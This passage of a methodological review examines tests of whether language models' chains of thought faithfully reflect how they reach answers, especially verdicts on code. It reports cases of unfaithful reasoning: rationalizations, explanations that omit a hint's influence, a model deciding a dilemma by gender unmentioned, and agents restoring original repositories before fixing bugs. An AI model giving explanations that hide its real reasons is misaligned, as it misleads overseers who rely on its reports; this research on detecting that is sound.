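Angdembay and colleagues explain the inversion by arguing that a model that really solved the problem can derive the answer again when a step is missing, which keeps its score low, while a rationalization tied closely to a predetermined answer can't recover and scores high. They conclude that the score measures how tightly the answer is coupled to the text. The average scores fit this account, at 0.230 for faithful chains with correct answers and 0.405 for unfaithful ones.

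The part about rationalizations is harder to accept. If the model settled on the answer before writing anything, it presumably did so from the question, which is still in the prompt after a step is removed, so the answer should stay the same. Question difficulty may be a simpler explanation. On a hard question the model is unsure, so removing a step changes the probability more, and the model may also write the kind of disjointed reasoning that annotators call unfaithful. This would explain why chains with incorrect answers had high scores whether the annotators labelled them faithful (0.371) or unfaithful (0.397).

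The researchers also tested the score without human labels. They took problems that a model had answered incorrectly, suggested the right answer, and kept the chains that switched to it without mentioning the suggestion. When they compared these with chains from problems the model had solved unaided, the score again did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen. But the problems in the first group were also harder, and the researchers acknowledge that the comparison confirms their account of coupling more than it provides independent evidence about faithfulness. Llama also solved 59% of the problems on one fresh attempt without the suggestion, so many of its switches could have happened without it.

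They also cite Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, who found AUROCs below 0.5 for related perturbation tests on tasks built to have a known ground truth. That makes it less likely that the inversion is only an artifact of one set of labels.

### What the labels record

The annotators relied on signs in the text because, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge, the model's internal reasoning is unobservable. The most common sign was skipped steps, followed by selective explanation in favour of the chosen answer. But a model could skip a step when writing down reasoning it did use, and a smooth, complete chain could be a rationalization.

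The two annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.81 to 0.97 depending on the subject, but only after discussing their disagreements and discarding the cases they couldn't resolve. Their agreement therefore shows that they applied the criteria consistently, not that the criteria detect unfaithfulness. One published example looks doubtful even by those criteria. A model was asked what "coma" originally stood for. It noted that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep, concluded that it didn't stand for anything, and picked the right option. The annotators labelled its reasoning unfaithful because it overturns earlier reasoning without explanation, but none of its steps contradicts an earlier one.

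The labels have also changed since the benchmark's paper. The release that Angdembay and colleagues analysed has 107 unfaithful chains with correct answers, down from 185, and 281 faithful chains with incorrect answers, up from 189. The share of unfaithful chains that ended in an incorrect answer rose from 52% to 69%. With the older counts, the AUROC for incorrectness would be about 0.64 instead of 0.70. The documentation swapped the codes for correct and incorrect answers until July 2026, so anyone who relied on it would have analysed the wrong half of the data.

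These problems affect the better results as well as the inversion. The annotators probably knew which answers were wrong, as Angdembay's group points out, and this may have made them more suspicious of the reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg had warned against using human answer keys to test faithfulness, because such keys bring in beliefs about what the model *should* do. The judges, like the annotators, had only the text, and the faithfulness prompt in Shen's study describes the same two kinds of unfaithfulness as the annotators' instructions. A judge could therefore agree with the annotators by reading the text as they do, without detecting anything about how the model reached its answer.

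### Models with edited knowledge

Zaman and Srivastava tried to avoid human labels by editing the facts stored in a model. Their framework, Causal Diagnosticity, uses two edited copies of a model that should give the same answer for different reasons. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they edit one copy to represent her as a researcher and the other to represent her as a lawyer, so both should answer "no". The researcher explanation is faithful to the first copy, and the lawyer explanation is not. The test under evaluation scores both explanations on the first copy. Its diagnosticity is the share of explanation pairs in which the faithful one scores higher, with ties counted as half, so random scoring gives 0.5.

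In the main experiments, the researchers supplied the new facts in the prompt and wrote the explanations themselves or generated them to match. They used Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on fact-checking, analogies, counting objects, and questions that need several steps of reasoning. The filler test, which replaces the explanation with dots, had the highest average diagnosticity, 0.73 over the eight combinations of task and model. Early answering, which cuts the explanation short, averaged 0.65. Inserting mistakes (0.54) and paraphrasing (0.48) were close to chance.

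These figures are for graded versions of the tests, which measure how far the probability of the original answer falls. The usual yes-or-no versions, tested on Qwen, had diagnosticities between 0.44 and 0.57. On fact-checking, the filler test scored 0.83 in its graded form and exactly 0.50 in its yes-or-no form. Suppose removing the faithful explanation lowers the probability of "no" from 99% to 80%, while removing the unfaithful one lowers it only to 95%. The graded test scores the faithful explanation higher, but the yes-or-no test scores them equally because the answer stays the same both times. But the paraphrasing test did worse with graded scoring on three of the four tasks.

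For a yes-or-no test, a diagnosticity of 0.50 means the answer changes equally often for faithful and unfaithful explanations. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so knowing whether the answer changed gives no information about faithfulness.

The filler test's lead depends on the experimental setup. The researchers also tried changing the model's weights instead of its prompt, and having the edited models write their own explanations. The table gives the graded filler test's diagnosticity for Qwen.

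| Task | Fact in prompt, supplied explanation | Fact in weights, supplied explanation | Fact in prompt, model's own explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 0.828 | 0.498 | 0.485 |
| Analogies | 0.561 | 0.768 | 0.495 |
| Object counting | 0.630 | 0.496 | 0.528 |
| Multi-step questions | 0.682 | not tested | 0.507 |

Failed edits could account for some of these differences. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether the supposedly faithful explanation was more probable than the unfaithful one under each edited model. When the edit put new facts in the prompt, this was nearly always true for fact-checking but true less than half the time for analogies, perhaps because the new facts contradicted well-known capitals. Changing the weights worked better for analogies and counting but much worse for fact-checking, so the 0.498 there isn't a fair test. The fall to 0.485 with the model's own explanations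 is more worrying, because the prompt edits for fact-checking had worked. The researchers found no statistically significant difference overall between supplied explanations and the model's own, but the last column is the closest to ordinary use, and every figure in it is near 0.5.

Even successful edits create an unusual kind of unfaithful explanation. The edited model's prompt describes Rihanna as a researcher, but the unfaithful explanation calls her a lawyer. The filler test might be detecting this contradiction. Text that conflicts with the prompt probably supports the answer less, so removing it would affect the answer less. The test may therefore miss a pretext that is true. In the `largest` example, the statement that `best` starts at 0 is true whether the model used it or added it as a pretext.

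The results also vary with model size. In further experiments on fact-checking, inserting mistakes favoured the faithful explanation in 68% of cases for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, but in only 32% for one with 72 billion.

The results also depend on how the tests are scored. In an earlier preprint, Zaman and Srivastava counted ties as failures and found paraphrasing the most reliable test. The published paper treats ties differently, but that can't fully explain why the filler test ranks first there. On fact-checking with Gemma, the filler test ranked the faithful explanation higher in 28% of pairs in the preprint. Even if every other pair had been a tie, the new rule would have raised this only to 64%, but the published figure is 89%. The published paper notes that results depend heavily on whether the score ignores the direction of a change in probability, which could account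 for some of the difference.

In *CASE*, Wang and colleagues cite the published ranking as their reason for using the filler and early-answering tests to measure whether their training method makes reasoning more faithful. But if the ranking holds only for supplied explanations, it doesn't show that these tests can measure improvements in reasoning that a model writes for itself.

### Disagreement between tests

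If these tests all measured faithfulness, they should tend to agree. According to *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026), Parcalabescu and Frank found that perturbation tests often label the same chain of thought differently. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues compared a measure based on a model's internal features with the perturbation tests from Lanham's group. On logic questions with Llama 3.1 8B, the correlations were only about 0.10.

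They expect such low correlations because each test probes a different dimension, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* similarly recommends treating the tests as a family. That explanation may be right, but correlations would also be low if some of the tests measured very little. In either case, a researcher who reports one test should say what it measured, such as sensitivity to missing steps, instead of calling the result faithfulness.

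### The missing rates for code

Neither FaithCoT-Bench nor Causal Diagnosticity contains verdicts about code. Causal Diagnosticity also can't evaluate tests that edit the input and have the model write a new explanation, because its known pair of explanations no longer applies. Two of the designs most often used on code, editing the program and adding a cue, are tests of this kind.

Mathematics may be the closest guide to code, since each step in both algebra and an execution trace often depends on the one before. In FaithCoT-Bench, inserting mistakes worked best on algebra problems, which Shen and colleagues attribute to the tight causal links between steps. Kappa was 0.54 with Llama, the highest for any perturbation test in the study, but 0.11 with Qwen on the same question set. Anyone using such a test on code would therefore need to measure how well it works for the particular model as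 well as the particular task.

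## Controls that separate the explanations of a result

Without the right control, a test of reasoning can measure something much simpler. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, worked solutions to GSM8K mathematics problems, planted errors in the first, middle or last third of the steps, and asked for the answer. Errors in the last third cut accuracy from 97% to 21%, while errors elsewhere did not lower it. The model could have been relying on the late reasoning steps or on the solution's closing line, such as "The answer is 24", which belonged to the last third. When Garcia removed that line and kept all the reasoning, errors in the last third lowered accuracy by only 4 points instead of 76.

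Garcia also kept the reasoning correct and changed only the stated answer. In three models with about 7 billion parameters, accuracy fell from at least 99% to 2% or less. Two of those results came from a more strongly worded final line. With the plain line, Qwen 2.5 7B still got 41% of the answers right and followed the wrong one 59% of the time. The 14-billion-parameter model in the same family followed the wrong answer 6% of the time and the 32-billion one 1%, so the effect may be negligible in today's leading models.

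The 3B model still needed its reasoning steps to find an answer by itself, though it usually copied a stated answer when given one. When Garcia interrupted the model while it wrote its own solutions, its answers were right 1.5% of the time before the first step, 14% after two steps and 56% at the end.

A chain of thought about `largest` might end with "So the function is incorrect." If the tester changes the sentence about `best = 0` but not that last line, the model can copy its old verdict. If the tester changes both, the model can copy the new verdict. Neither result shows whether the model based its verdict on `best = 0`.

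Garcia presents part of the work as a replication of the mistake-insertion test by Lanham's group, but in the original test the model continued from the mistake and wrote its own ending. The problem arises mainly in tests that supply the rest of the chain, including its final line.

### Three checks on the chain

Garcia proposes three checks for any study that plants errors in a chain of thought:

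- Run the model on the question alone. If it does about as well without the chain, an answer that survives an edit says little about the chain. The 3B model got only 6% of the GSM8K problems right this way, so it did need the supplied solutions.
- Describe the answer format by recording where the chain states its answer. If the answer is always in the last line, repeat the test without that line.
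- Plant errors at every position. On synthetic problems whose last steps didn't restate the answer, errors in the first third cut the accuracy of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, from 80% to 3%, while errors in the last third cut it only to 70%. This is the reverse of the GSM8K pattern.

Removing a line can have side effects. In one version, Garcia replaced the answer line with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." Qwen 2.5 7B then put a minus sign in front of 94 of 100 answers. A more neutral sentence avoided most of this, but accuracy without planted errors was still only 27%, compared with 61% in the original format. Garcia also looked separately at the 76 problems that the model got right in both formats. Errors in the last third made 74 of these answers wrong with the answer line present and 8 with it removed. This supports the main finding, but only for problems that the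 model could solve in both formats.

### A protocol for a code verdict

Garcia's checks concern the layout of a chain of thought. A test of a code verdict must also account for unstable verdicts and faulty program edits. The table lists each control with the rival explanation it addresses.

| Control | Rival explanation |
|---|---|
| Run the unedited input again | The verdict would have changed anyway. |
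| Make an irrelevant edit of equal size | Any change to the text unsettles the model. |
| Make a matched meaning-changing edit | The model never changes its verdict, or it reacts to how the line looks. |
| Execute the edited program or check its equivalence | The edit did something the tester didn't intend. |
| Paraphrase the explanation | The model reacts to new wording, whatever it says. |
| Get a verdict without any explanation | The model doesn't need the explanation to reach the verdict. |
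| Sort results by confidence and correctness | A few close calls or lucky answers produce the whole effect. |
| Record log-odds as well as flips | The edit had an effect too small to flip the verdict, or a tiny effect flipped a close call. |

### How many repeat runs

Repeat runs measure how often verdicts change without an edit. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four models compare chatbot answers ten times each at temperature 0. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% overall, but about 40% on the items where its verdict changed at least once. A tester therefore can't use another model's baseline, or apply an average baseline to a close case. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs.

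Baselines for code also depend on the task. Lam and colleagues sampled three direct answers to each question about a program's input or output, and in 95.78% of 241,944 cases the three were all right or all wrong. In the remaining cases, two of the three possible pairs differed in correctness, so any two runs disagreed on correctness about 2.8% of the time. This understates how often the answer itself changed, because two different wrong outputs count as agreement.

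One clean run isn't enough to separate the effect of noise from a model's own inconsistency. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) compares a model's judgment of a noisy text with its judgment of the clean text, and argues that this removes the model's inherent inconsistency. The comparison does remove differences between models, such as one model's general preference for a certain answer. But unless the model is fully deterministic, some judgments would have changed on a second clean run, and those changes would be counted as effects of the noise.

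A baseline from two runs is also uncertain. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), 221 of 4,116 results (5.37%) changed between two runs, and the paper treats a margin of 5.78% as larger than the noise. Sampling error alone would allow a true rate from about 4.7% to 6.1%, which includes the 5.78% margin. The paper acknowledges that a different estimate could reverse the conclusion, and that different settings in the two runs may have caused some of the changes.

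Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Jagged Frontier*, built repeat runs into a test of coding agents, which are models that search and edit whole code repositories. The agents tried to fix each of 54 reported bugs 20 times in the original repository and once in each of 20 rewritten versions. Using every rewrite only once may look careless, but it is the most efficient way to estimate the average effect. Suppose the tester can afford *R* edited runs and uses each rewrite *K* times. Let σ² be the variance in the success rate from one rewrite to another, and ν the average variance between runs on the same rewrite. The variance of the estimated success rate is then

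```
(K × σ² + ν) / R
```

With *R* = 20, σ² = 0.02 and ν = 0.18, this is 0.010 if each rewrite gets one run and 0.014 if each gets five. A new rewrite samples both kinds of variation, while a rerun samples only the second. But the tester has to rerun an edited program to find out whether that edit changed a particular verdict.

The rewrites lowered the share of bugs fixed by at most 6.7 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant in 6 of 16 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark. The evidence for individual bugs was much weaker, since only 14 of 432 comparisons (3%) had a 95% interval that excluded zero, and chance alone could produce that many. The study therefore shows that the rewrites did some harm on average, but it can't reliably show which bugs they made harder to fix.

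### Matched edits to the program

In `largest`, replacing `best = 0` with `best = xs[0]` repairs the fault. Replacing `for x in xs` with `for x in xs[:]` is an irrelevant edit of about the same size, because the function then loops over a copy of the list and returns the same results. If both edits flip the verdict equally often, the fact that the first one repairs the fault may have had no effect.

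A third edit, from `best = 0` to `best = 1`, changes what the function does but leaves it faulty, since it now returns 1 for `[-3, -1]`. This helps with a rival explanation that the repair alone can't address, that the model distrusts any variable that starts at 0:

| Edit | Function afterwards | Model that judges behaviour | Model that distrusts an initial 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `best = xs[0]` | correct | correct | correct |
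| `best = 1` | faulty | incorrect | correct |
| `for x in xs[:]` | faulty | incorrect | incorrect |

Interpreting invariance also requires edits that change what the program does. A model that calls every program incorrect will pass every renaming test, and only a test with a repaired program will show that its verdict stays the same when the code becomes correct.

Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, found a similar problem in systems that translate mathematical reasoning into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They paired valid reasoning steps with versions containing a planted error. Goedel, the specialised system that did best on valid steps, was also the most likely to turn an invalid step into a provable statement, silently correcting the error. A test with only valid steps would have missed this. ("Faithful" in their paper means that the translation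 preserves the meaning of the step.)

The researchers also had three language models check the 12,784 planted errors, and the models judged that 97.8% had made the step invalid. Excluding the rest changed no main score by more than 0.01. Tests of code explanations should likewise report results with failed edits excluded.

### Checking what an edit did

Program edits meant to preserve meaning often change what the code does. In *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025) collected 39 such transformations from four earlier publications and applied them to functions from a vulnerability dataset. They inspected up to 20 results for each transformation by hand and found that 23 of the 39 changed the code's behavior.

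Converting a `for` loop to a `while` loop can change what a program does. In languages such as C, a `for` loop updates its counter after every pass, even if a `continue` statement cuts the pass short. If the tester moves the update to the end of a `while` loop, `continue` skips it, and the program may run forever. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026) handles such cases by restricting where each rewrite may apply, then compiling complete programs and comparing their behaviour on test inputs. Code fragments that lack the definitions they depend on get only a syntax check, so verdicts on edited fragments are weaker evidence.

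A tester can check a small function on far more inputs than the usual tests cover. There are 2,800 lists of one to four whole numbers between −3 and 3, and a computer can compare the original and edited versions of `largest` on all of them almost instantly. This comparison would show that `best = xs[0]` changes the function's meaning. Agreement on every list wouldn't prove that two versions are equivalent, since they could still differ on longer lists or larger numbers.

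With agents, the tester must also check that the agent did not undo the edit. Mahmud and colleagues found that some agents recognized the rewritten code as obfuscated and restored the original repository before fixing the bug. A successful fix in such a run does not show how well the agent handles the rewritten code.

### Controls for the explanation

Suppose the tester changes the explanation's claim about `best = 0`, and 40% of the verdicts flip. If paraphrasing the original claim flips 35%, most of the effect probably comes from replacing the text. If it flips only 3%, the claim's content matters. The same source should write both versions, because a model may respond differently to its own sentences than to someone else's, as Macar and colleagues found.

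When the verdict stays the same, the model may have overlooked the edit. Saffarini's *Decorative Chain-of-Thought* therefore counts an unchanged answer as a failure of the chain of thought only if the model can also repeat the corrupted reasoning on demand. About a fifth of the trials with eleven leading models showed this failure. A model that passes this check could probably read the planted error. But it may have noticed the error and rejected it, so the tester also needs to look for corrections in the continuation.

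Getting a verdict without an explanation shows whether the model needs written reasoning for this program. The tester should change as little else as possible, since Jin and Chen found that merely asking for an explanation can change the verdict. To avoid this, the tester can keep the request but have the model give its verdict first.

### Confidence, correctness and graded measures

A flip rate over all programs combines close calls with verdicts that the model almost never changes. The tester should report these groups separately, and should also split verdicts that were originally right from those that were wrong. The runs used to sort verdicts into groups should not be reused to measure the effect of the edit. Otherwise ordinary variation between runs will look like damage from the edit, as it may have in Haroon and colleagues' study.

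Log-odds can show an effect on verdicts that are too confident to flip. To measure it, the tester needs the model's own probabilities for the words of the verdict, because twenty repeat runs can't distinguish a probability of 99.9% from 99%. If the model writes a chain of thought first, the verdict may be almost certain by the end of the chain, even if another chain would have led to the opposite verdict. The tester therefore has to sample many chains to estimate the probability of the verdict given only the program.

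Graded measures can also mislead. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) compared several of them on two models, using questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of its chains of thought, and a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters did so in 54.3%. One measure blocked the answer's access to the chain of thought and recorded how far the answer's probabilities moved. They should have moved further for Qwen3-8B, which acknowledged the hint more often, but they moved less. Measures based on gradients (how strongly small changes in each part of the text would affect the answer) ranked the two models as expected. This is weak evidence for those measures, because a random ranking of two models would be correct half the time.

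A second measure, which blocked access to the prompt, failed on a model trained to repair code. The model's answers were nearly certain, and the score depended strongly on the little uncertainty that remained. Jia and colleagues concluded that the measure partly reflected this uncertainty instead of reliance on the prompt. Graded scores therefore need to be sorted by confidence, as flips do.

### An example with 200 programs

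Suppose a tester has 200 programs, each with one known fault. A model has called every one "incorrect" and cited the right fault. The tester now gets three more verdicts for each program: one on the unedited version, one after renaming its variables, and one after repairing the cited fault. The tester also runs the edited programs and confirms that the renamed ones behave as before and the repaired ones work.

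The verdict changes to "correct" for 24 programs on the repeat run, 30 after renaming and 140 after the repair. A careless report would say that renaming changed 15% of the verdicts. But 12% changed without any edit, and 10 programs changed both times:

| | Changed after renaming | Unchanged after renaming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Changed on repeat run** | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| **Unchanged on repeat run** | 20 | 156 | 176 |
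| **Total** | 30 | 170 | 200 |

The exact form of McNemar's test compares renaming with a repeat run using only the 34 discordant programs, of which 20 changed verdict only after renaming and 14 only on the repeat run. The 10 programs that changed both times and the 156 that never changed don't help to distinguish the two. If renaming has no effect, each discordant program is equally likely to fall on either side. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 14 would then have a probability of about 0.39, so the result is compatible with noise. Garcia used the same kind of test on the 4-point fall in accuracy, where 18 answers got worse and 6 got better. A split at least that uneven would have a probability of only about 0.02 by chance.

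The best estimate is that renaming changes an extra 3% of verdicts, but the 95% interval runs from about −3% to 9%, so the test doesn't show that renaming has no effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 3 points, the tester would need about 1,500 programs with this much noise, or more runs on each of the 200.

The repair, by contrast, changed the verdicts on 140 programs, while the repeat run changed 24. The difference of 116 is 58% of the programs. Even if no program changed in both, the programs that changed in only one would split 140 to 24, which is far too uneven to be explained by chance. Many of these verdicts therefore depended on something that the repair altered.

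The 140 changed verdicts do not show that the explanations produced the verdicts. A model that found each fault directly in the code, without using its explanation, could give the same results. So could a model that reacted to how the faulty lines looked, unless the tester also tried edits like `best = 1`. The 70% figure is not an estimate of the share of faithful explanations, because some of the 140 verdicts would have changed anyway, and an explanation can be faithful even when the verdict doesn't change.

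The 60 programs that the model still called incorrect need another control. The execution checks make a second real fault unlikely, but Jin and Chen found that models often reject programs that work. The tester should therefore give the model similar programs that never had a fault. If it rejects 30% of those too, the 60 rejections may reflect a general tendency to find fault and are weak evidence about the original explanations. If it rejects only 5%, the tester should examine what the model now says about the repaired lines.

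### What the controls leave open

Even together, these controls can't rule out that an edit changes how the model reaches its verdict. In the addition problems that Kang and colleagues studied, the model seemed to stop using a number because it was wrong. A paraphrase wouldn't reveal this, since it agrees with the program and gives the model nothing to reject. An irrelevant edit wouldn't reveal it either, nor would a repeat run, which contains no edit. A false statement about `best = 0` is the edit most likely to make the model stop using its explanation, and it is also the edit whose effect the tester wants to measure.

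An unedited run shows which explanation and verdict the model produced, but not which verdict it would have given with a different explanation. Editing the explanation shows how the model responds to a different one, but only in runs where someone has altered the text. The tester can instead collect many unedited runs on one program and check whether the model answers "incorrect" more often when its chain of thought mentions `best = 0`. But a model that detects the fault before writing anything would tend both to mention it and to answer "incorrect", even if the written explanation had no influence on the verdict.

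## Testing the predictions that an explanation makes

A tester can also leave the explanation unchanged and work out what it implies about other programs. If a model answered "incorrect" for `largest` because `best` starts at 0, the explanation implies that it will answer "correct" once that line is repaired and "incorrect" for another function with the same fault. The tester asks about those programs and compares the model's answers with the implied ones. This method doesn't insert a false statement that the model could detect and reject. It also works for explanations written after the verdict.

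### What the explanation of `largest` implies

Suppose the explanation is that `best` starts at 0, so the function fails when every number is negative.

| What the tester does next | Answer that the explanation implies |
|---|---|
| Replaces `best = 0` with `best = xs[0]` | "Correct", if the function has no other fault |
| Renames `best` to `v1` | "Incorrect", because of the same line |
| Adds to the task description that the numbers are never negative | "Correct" |
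| Shows a function that finds the warmest Celsius temperature, starting from `top = 0` | "Incorrect", because of `top = 0` |
| Shows a function that adds up a list, starting from `total = 0` | "Correct" |
| Asks for a list on which `largest` fails | A list with only negative numbers |

A model that treats any variable starting at 0 as a bug would give the answer the explanation implies for the temperatures but not for the sum. Changing the task description is useful because the code stays the same, so a model that reacts only to how `best = 0` looks should give the same verdict.

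These answers don't follow from the explanation alone. The model must also read the new program correctly and judge it by the same standard. It might miss `top = 0` in a 200-line program just because the line is harder to find there. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, warn against straying too far from the original question, with an example from earlier work. A model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. This explanation doesn't settle whether the model will also answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, because that depends on what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

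### Why yes-or-no verdicts are weak tests

Only two verdicts are possible, so any change after the repair gives the one the explanation implies. The model therefore passes the test whether it checked the new line, reacted to the look of `xs[0]`, or would have changed its verdict anyway.

Suppose a model that used its explanation gives the answer the explanation implies after 90% of edits, while a model whose explanation is a pretext changes its answer after 30% of edits for unrelated reasons. If the tester asks for verdicts, the second model passes 30% of the time, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the tester asks for an output, and the second model's changed answers are spread evenly over ten values, it passes 3% of the time and the ratio is 30. Starting from even odds, one pass would raise the probability that the model used its explanation to 75% with verdicts and about 97% with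 outputs.

Predicted outputs have a different weakness. If the explanation is sound, a model that can trace code will give the right output whether or not it used the explanation. A false explanation makes a better test because it can imply a wrong output. Suppose the model claims that the loop in the original `largest` skips the last element. For `[2, 5]` that implies an output of 2, but the function returns 5. If the model predicts 5, it doesn't read the loop as it claimed, at least when it traces the code. If it predicts 2, it probably does misread the loop, and its explanation may well be faithful although it is unsound. Somov and colleagues created a similar conflict by editing traces, but here the model made the error itself.

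Failing inputs can show which fault the model detected. In the version of `largest` with two faults, the list `[2, 5]` fails only because the loop skips its last element. If a model cites `best = 0` but gives `[2, 5]` as its failing input, it has found a fault that its explanation left out. Asking for a fault's location also allows many wrong answers, since a 50-line program has 49 other lines. That is why Lu and colleagues learned more by checking the stated causes as well as the verdicts on their pairs of vulnerable and patched programs, for which the right verdicts were opposite.

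Questions with two possible answers make scoring easier. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, kept only questions with two options, so that a model influenced by a cue must have moved either toward it or away from it. With four options, a model might switch between two answers that the cue doesn't mention, and such a switch is hard to interpret. But with two options, a model that switches at random away from an unhinted answer always reaches the hinted one, compared with a third of the time with four.

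### Changing what the model called decisive

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, propose a formal version of this kind of test. Let *p* be the prompt, *c* the chain of thought and *a* the answer. The tester finds the factors that *c* describes as decisive and builds a second prompt *p*′ in which they are different. The model answers *p*′ with *a*′, and the score is

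```
φ = 1[c explains the difference between (p, a) and (p′, a′)] − 1
```

The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so a consistent pair scores 0 and an inconsistent pair scores −1. For `largest`, *p*′ would contain the repaired line, and a second verdict of "incorrect" would score −1. The paper gives no experimental results for this score.

The score concerns faithfulness because it compares the explanation with the model's behaviour, whether or not the cited fault is real. But consistency alone doesn't make a model useful. A model that rejects every program and explains that all code has bugs would never contradict itself. Pres and colleagues recognize this kind of problem and suggest combining consistency with ordinary training for helpfulness.

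The test wrongly gives a faithful explanation a score of −1 when the verdict has another sufficient cause, because repairing the cited fault then doesn't change the verdict. It can also miss an influential factor that the model didn't name, because the tester changes only the named factors. Suppose a model answers "incorrect" only when it sees both a faulty line and a beginner's name on the code. If it cites only the line, its explanation passes, because repairing the line changes the verdict. To detect the omission, the tester must also remove the beginner's name, which shouldn't affect the verdict if the explanation is right.

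### Whether explanations help an observer

Mayne and colleagues measured how much explanations help someone else predict a model's answers. They used yes-or-no questions about tabular data, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon quit, along with moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. They paired each question with another from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, which gave 7,000 pairs from seven datasets.

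An observer, which was another language model, saw the first question, the answer and the second question, and predicted the model's second answer. It then predicted again with the model's explanation of its first answer. The researchers averaged the accuracy of five observers and calculated what they call the normalized simulatability gain:

```
gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)
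```

If observers are right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or about 33%, which means that observers make a third fewer errors with the explanations.

All 18 models had a positive gain, ranging from 11.0% to 36.5%. These gains correspond to accuracy improvements of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The researchers randomly varied whether the explanation came before or after the answer. They got similar results with chains of thought.

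Any sensible discussion of the question might help an observer, whoever wrote it. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The replacements helped less, even when the other model was stronger. The original explanations therefore contained information about the model that wrote them, which is good evidence of some faithfulness on average. But that information need not be in the stated reasons. An observer who reads that a case is borderline can guess that a small change will reverse the answer, whatever reasons the explanation gives.

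Mayne's group also counted explanations that led all five observers to a wrong prediction. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures, and didn't mention gender in its explanation. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

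Each model answered each question only once, so some of these failures, possibly including this one, may be ordinary variation between runs.

Observers may also rely on their own knowledge instead of the explanation, an objection that *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) raises about human observers. Subtracting observers' accuracy without explanations from their accuracy with them removes much of this effect. For part of their question set, Hase and Potts also kept only questions where the observer and the model disagreed about the right answer. An observer relying on its own knowledge would mispredict the model on these questions, so it had to learn from the model's reasoning.

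Hase and Potts used such predictions to train models. They rewarded a chain of thought if it let an observer predict the model's answer to a related question. In one version, the original question contained a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and the related question did not. The chain of thought had to indicate whether the cue had influenced the answer. The score was the geometric mean of the observer's success when the cue had an influence and when it did not, so a model that attributed every answer to the cue would score zero.

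Training raised the score by about 35 points, but observers' accuracy on more general related questions rose by only about 2 points. The improvement also didn't extend to cues against an answer rather than for one. The models may therefore have learned to report a particular kind of influence more than to describe their reasoning in general.

### Repair explanations for altered programs

Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair*, applied a related idea to code. Their method, MetaReJ, examines systems that repair a faulty program and explain the repair. It works in four steps:

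1. MetaReJ edits the original faulty program, sometimes preserving its behaviour and sometimes changing it. It runs the tests and keeps an equivalent program only if it fails the same tests as the original, and a non-equivalent one only if it fails different tests.
2. It picks five programs of each kind and asks the model to explain how to fix them. The prompt includes the model's patch for the original program.
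3. It asks the same model whether each new explanation also applies to the original program. The answer should be "yes" for equivalent programs and "no" for the others.
4. It calculates the share of the ten answers that are wrong, counting "not sure" as half wrong. If the share is above 0.5, MetaReJ flags the original explanation as incorrect.

In one example, a Java function returns a stored piece of text without checking that it exists. A system called ReInFix correctly explained that the check was missing. Another, ThinkRepair, claimed that returning the stored text was the mistake, and its patch passed all the tests although it was wrong. MetaReJ rewrote the function as an equivalent version with nested conditions, which kept the fault, and made a second version in which `>= 0` became `> 0`. When asked whether its explanation applied to each version, ReInFix answered as expected both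 times. ThinkRepair got both answers wrong, saying that its explanation did not apply to the equivalent version but did apply to the other.

Two annotators labelled 1,756 explanations from three repair systems, and a third joined them when they disagreed or were unsure. They judged 69.3% of the explanations incorrect. The last column of the table shows the flag rate for incorrect explanations divided by the flag rate for correct ones.

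| Repair system | Underlying model | Incorrect explanations | Incorrect ones flagged | Correct ones flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkRepair | CodeLlama 13B | 87.5% | 72% | 23% | 3.1 |
| ReInFix | GPT-4o | 57.1% | 50% | 9% | 5.6 |
| MORepair | CodeLlama 13B | 70.7% | 70% | 28% | 2.5 |

A flag is therefore moderate evidence that an explanation is wrong. The researchers report that 96% of the flagged ThinkRepair explanations were incorrect, but so were 87.5% of all ThinkRepair explanations. They also call false alarms rare, which is hard to reconcile with rates of 23% and 28%. The underlying models are old, and newer ones may contradict themselves less.

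Both equivalent and non-equivalent edited programs were necessary. For MORepair, the correlation between MetaReJ's flags and the human labels was 0.39 with both kinds, 0.06 with only equivalent programs, and 0.02 with only non-equivalent ones.

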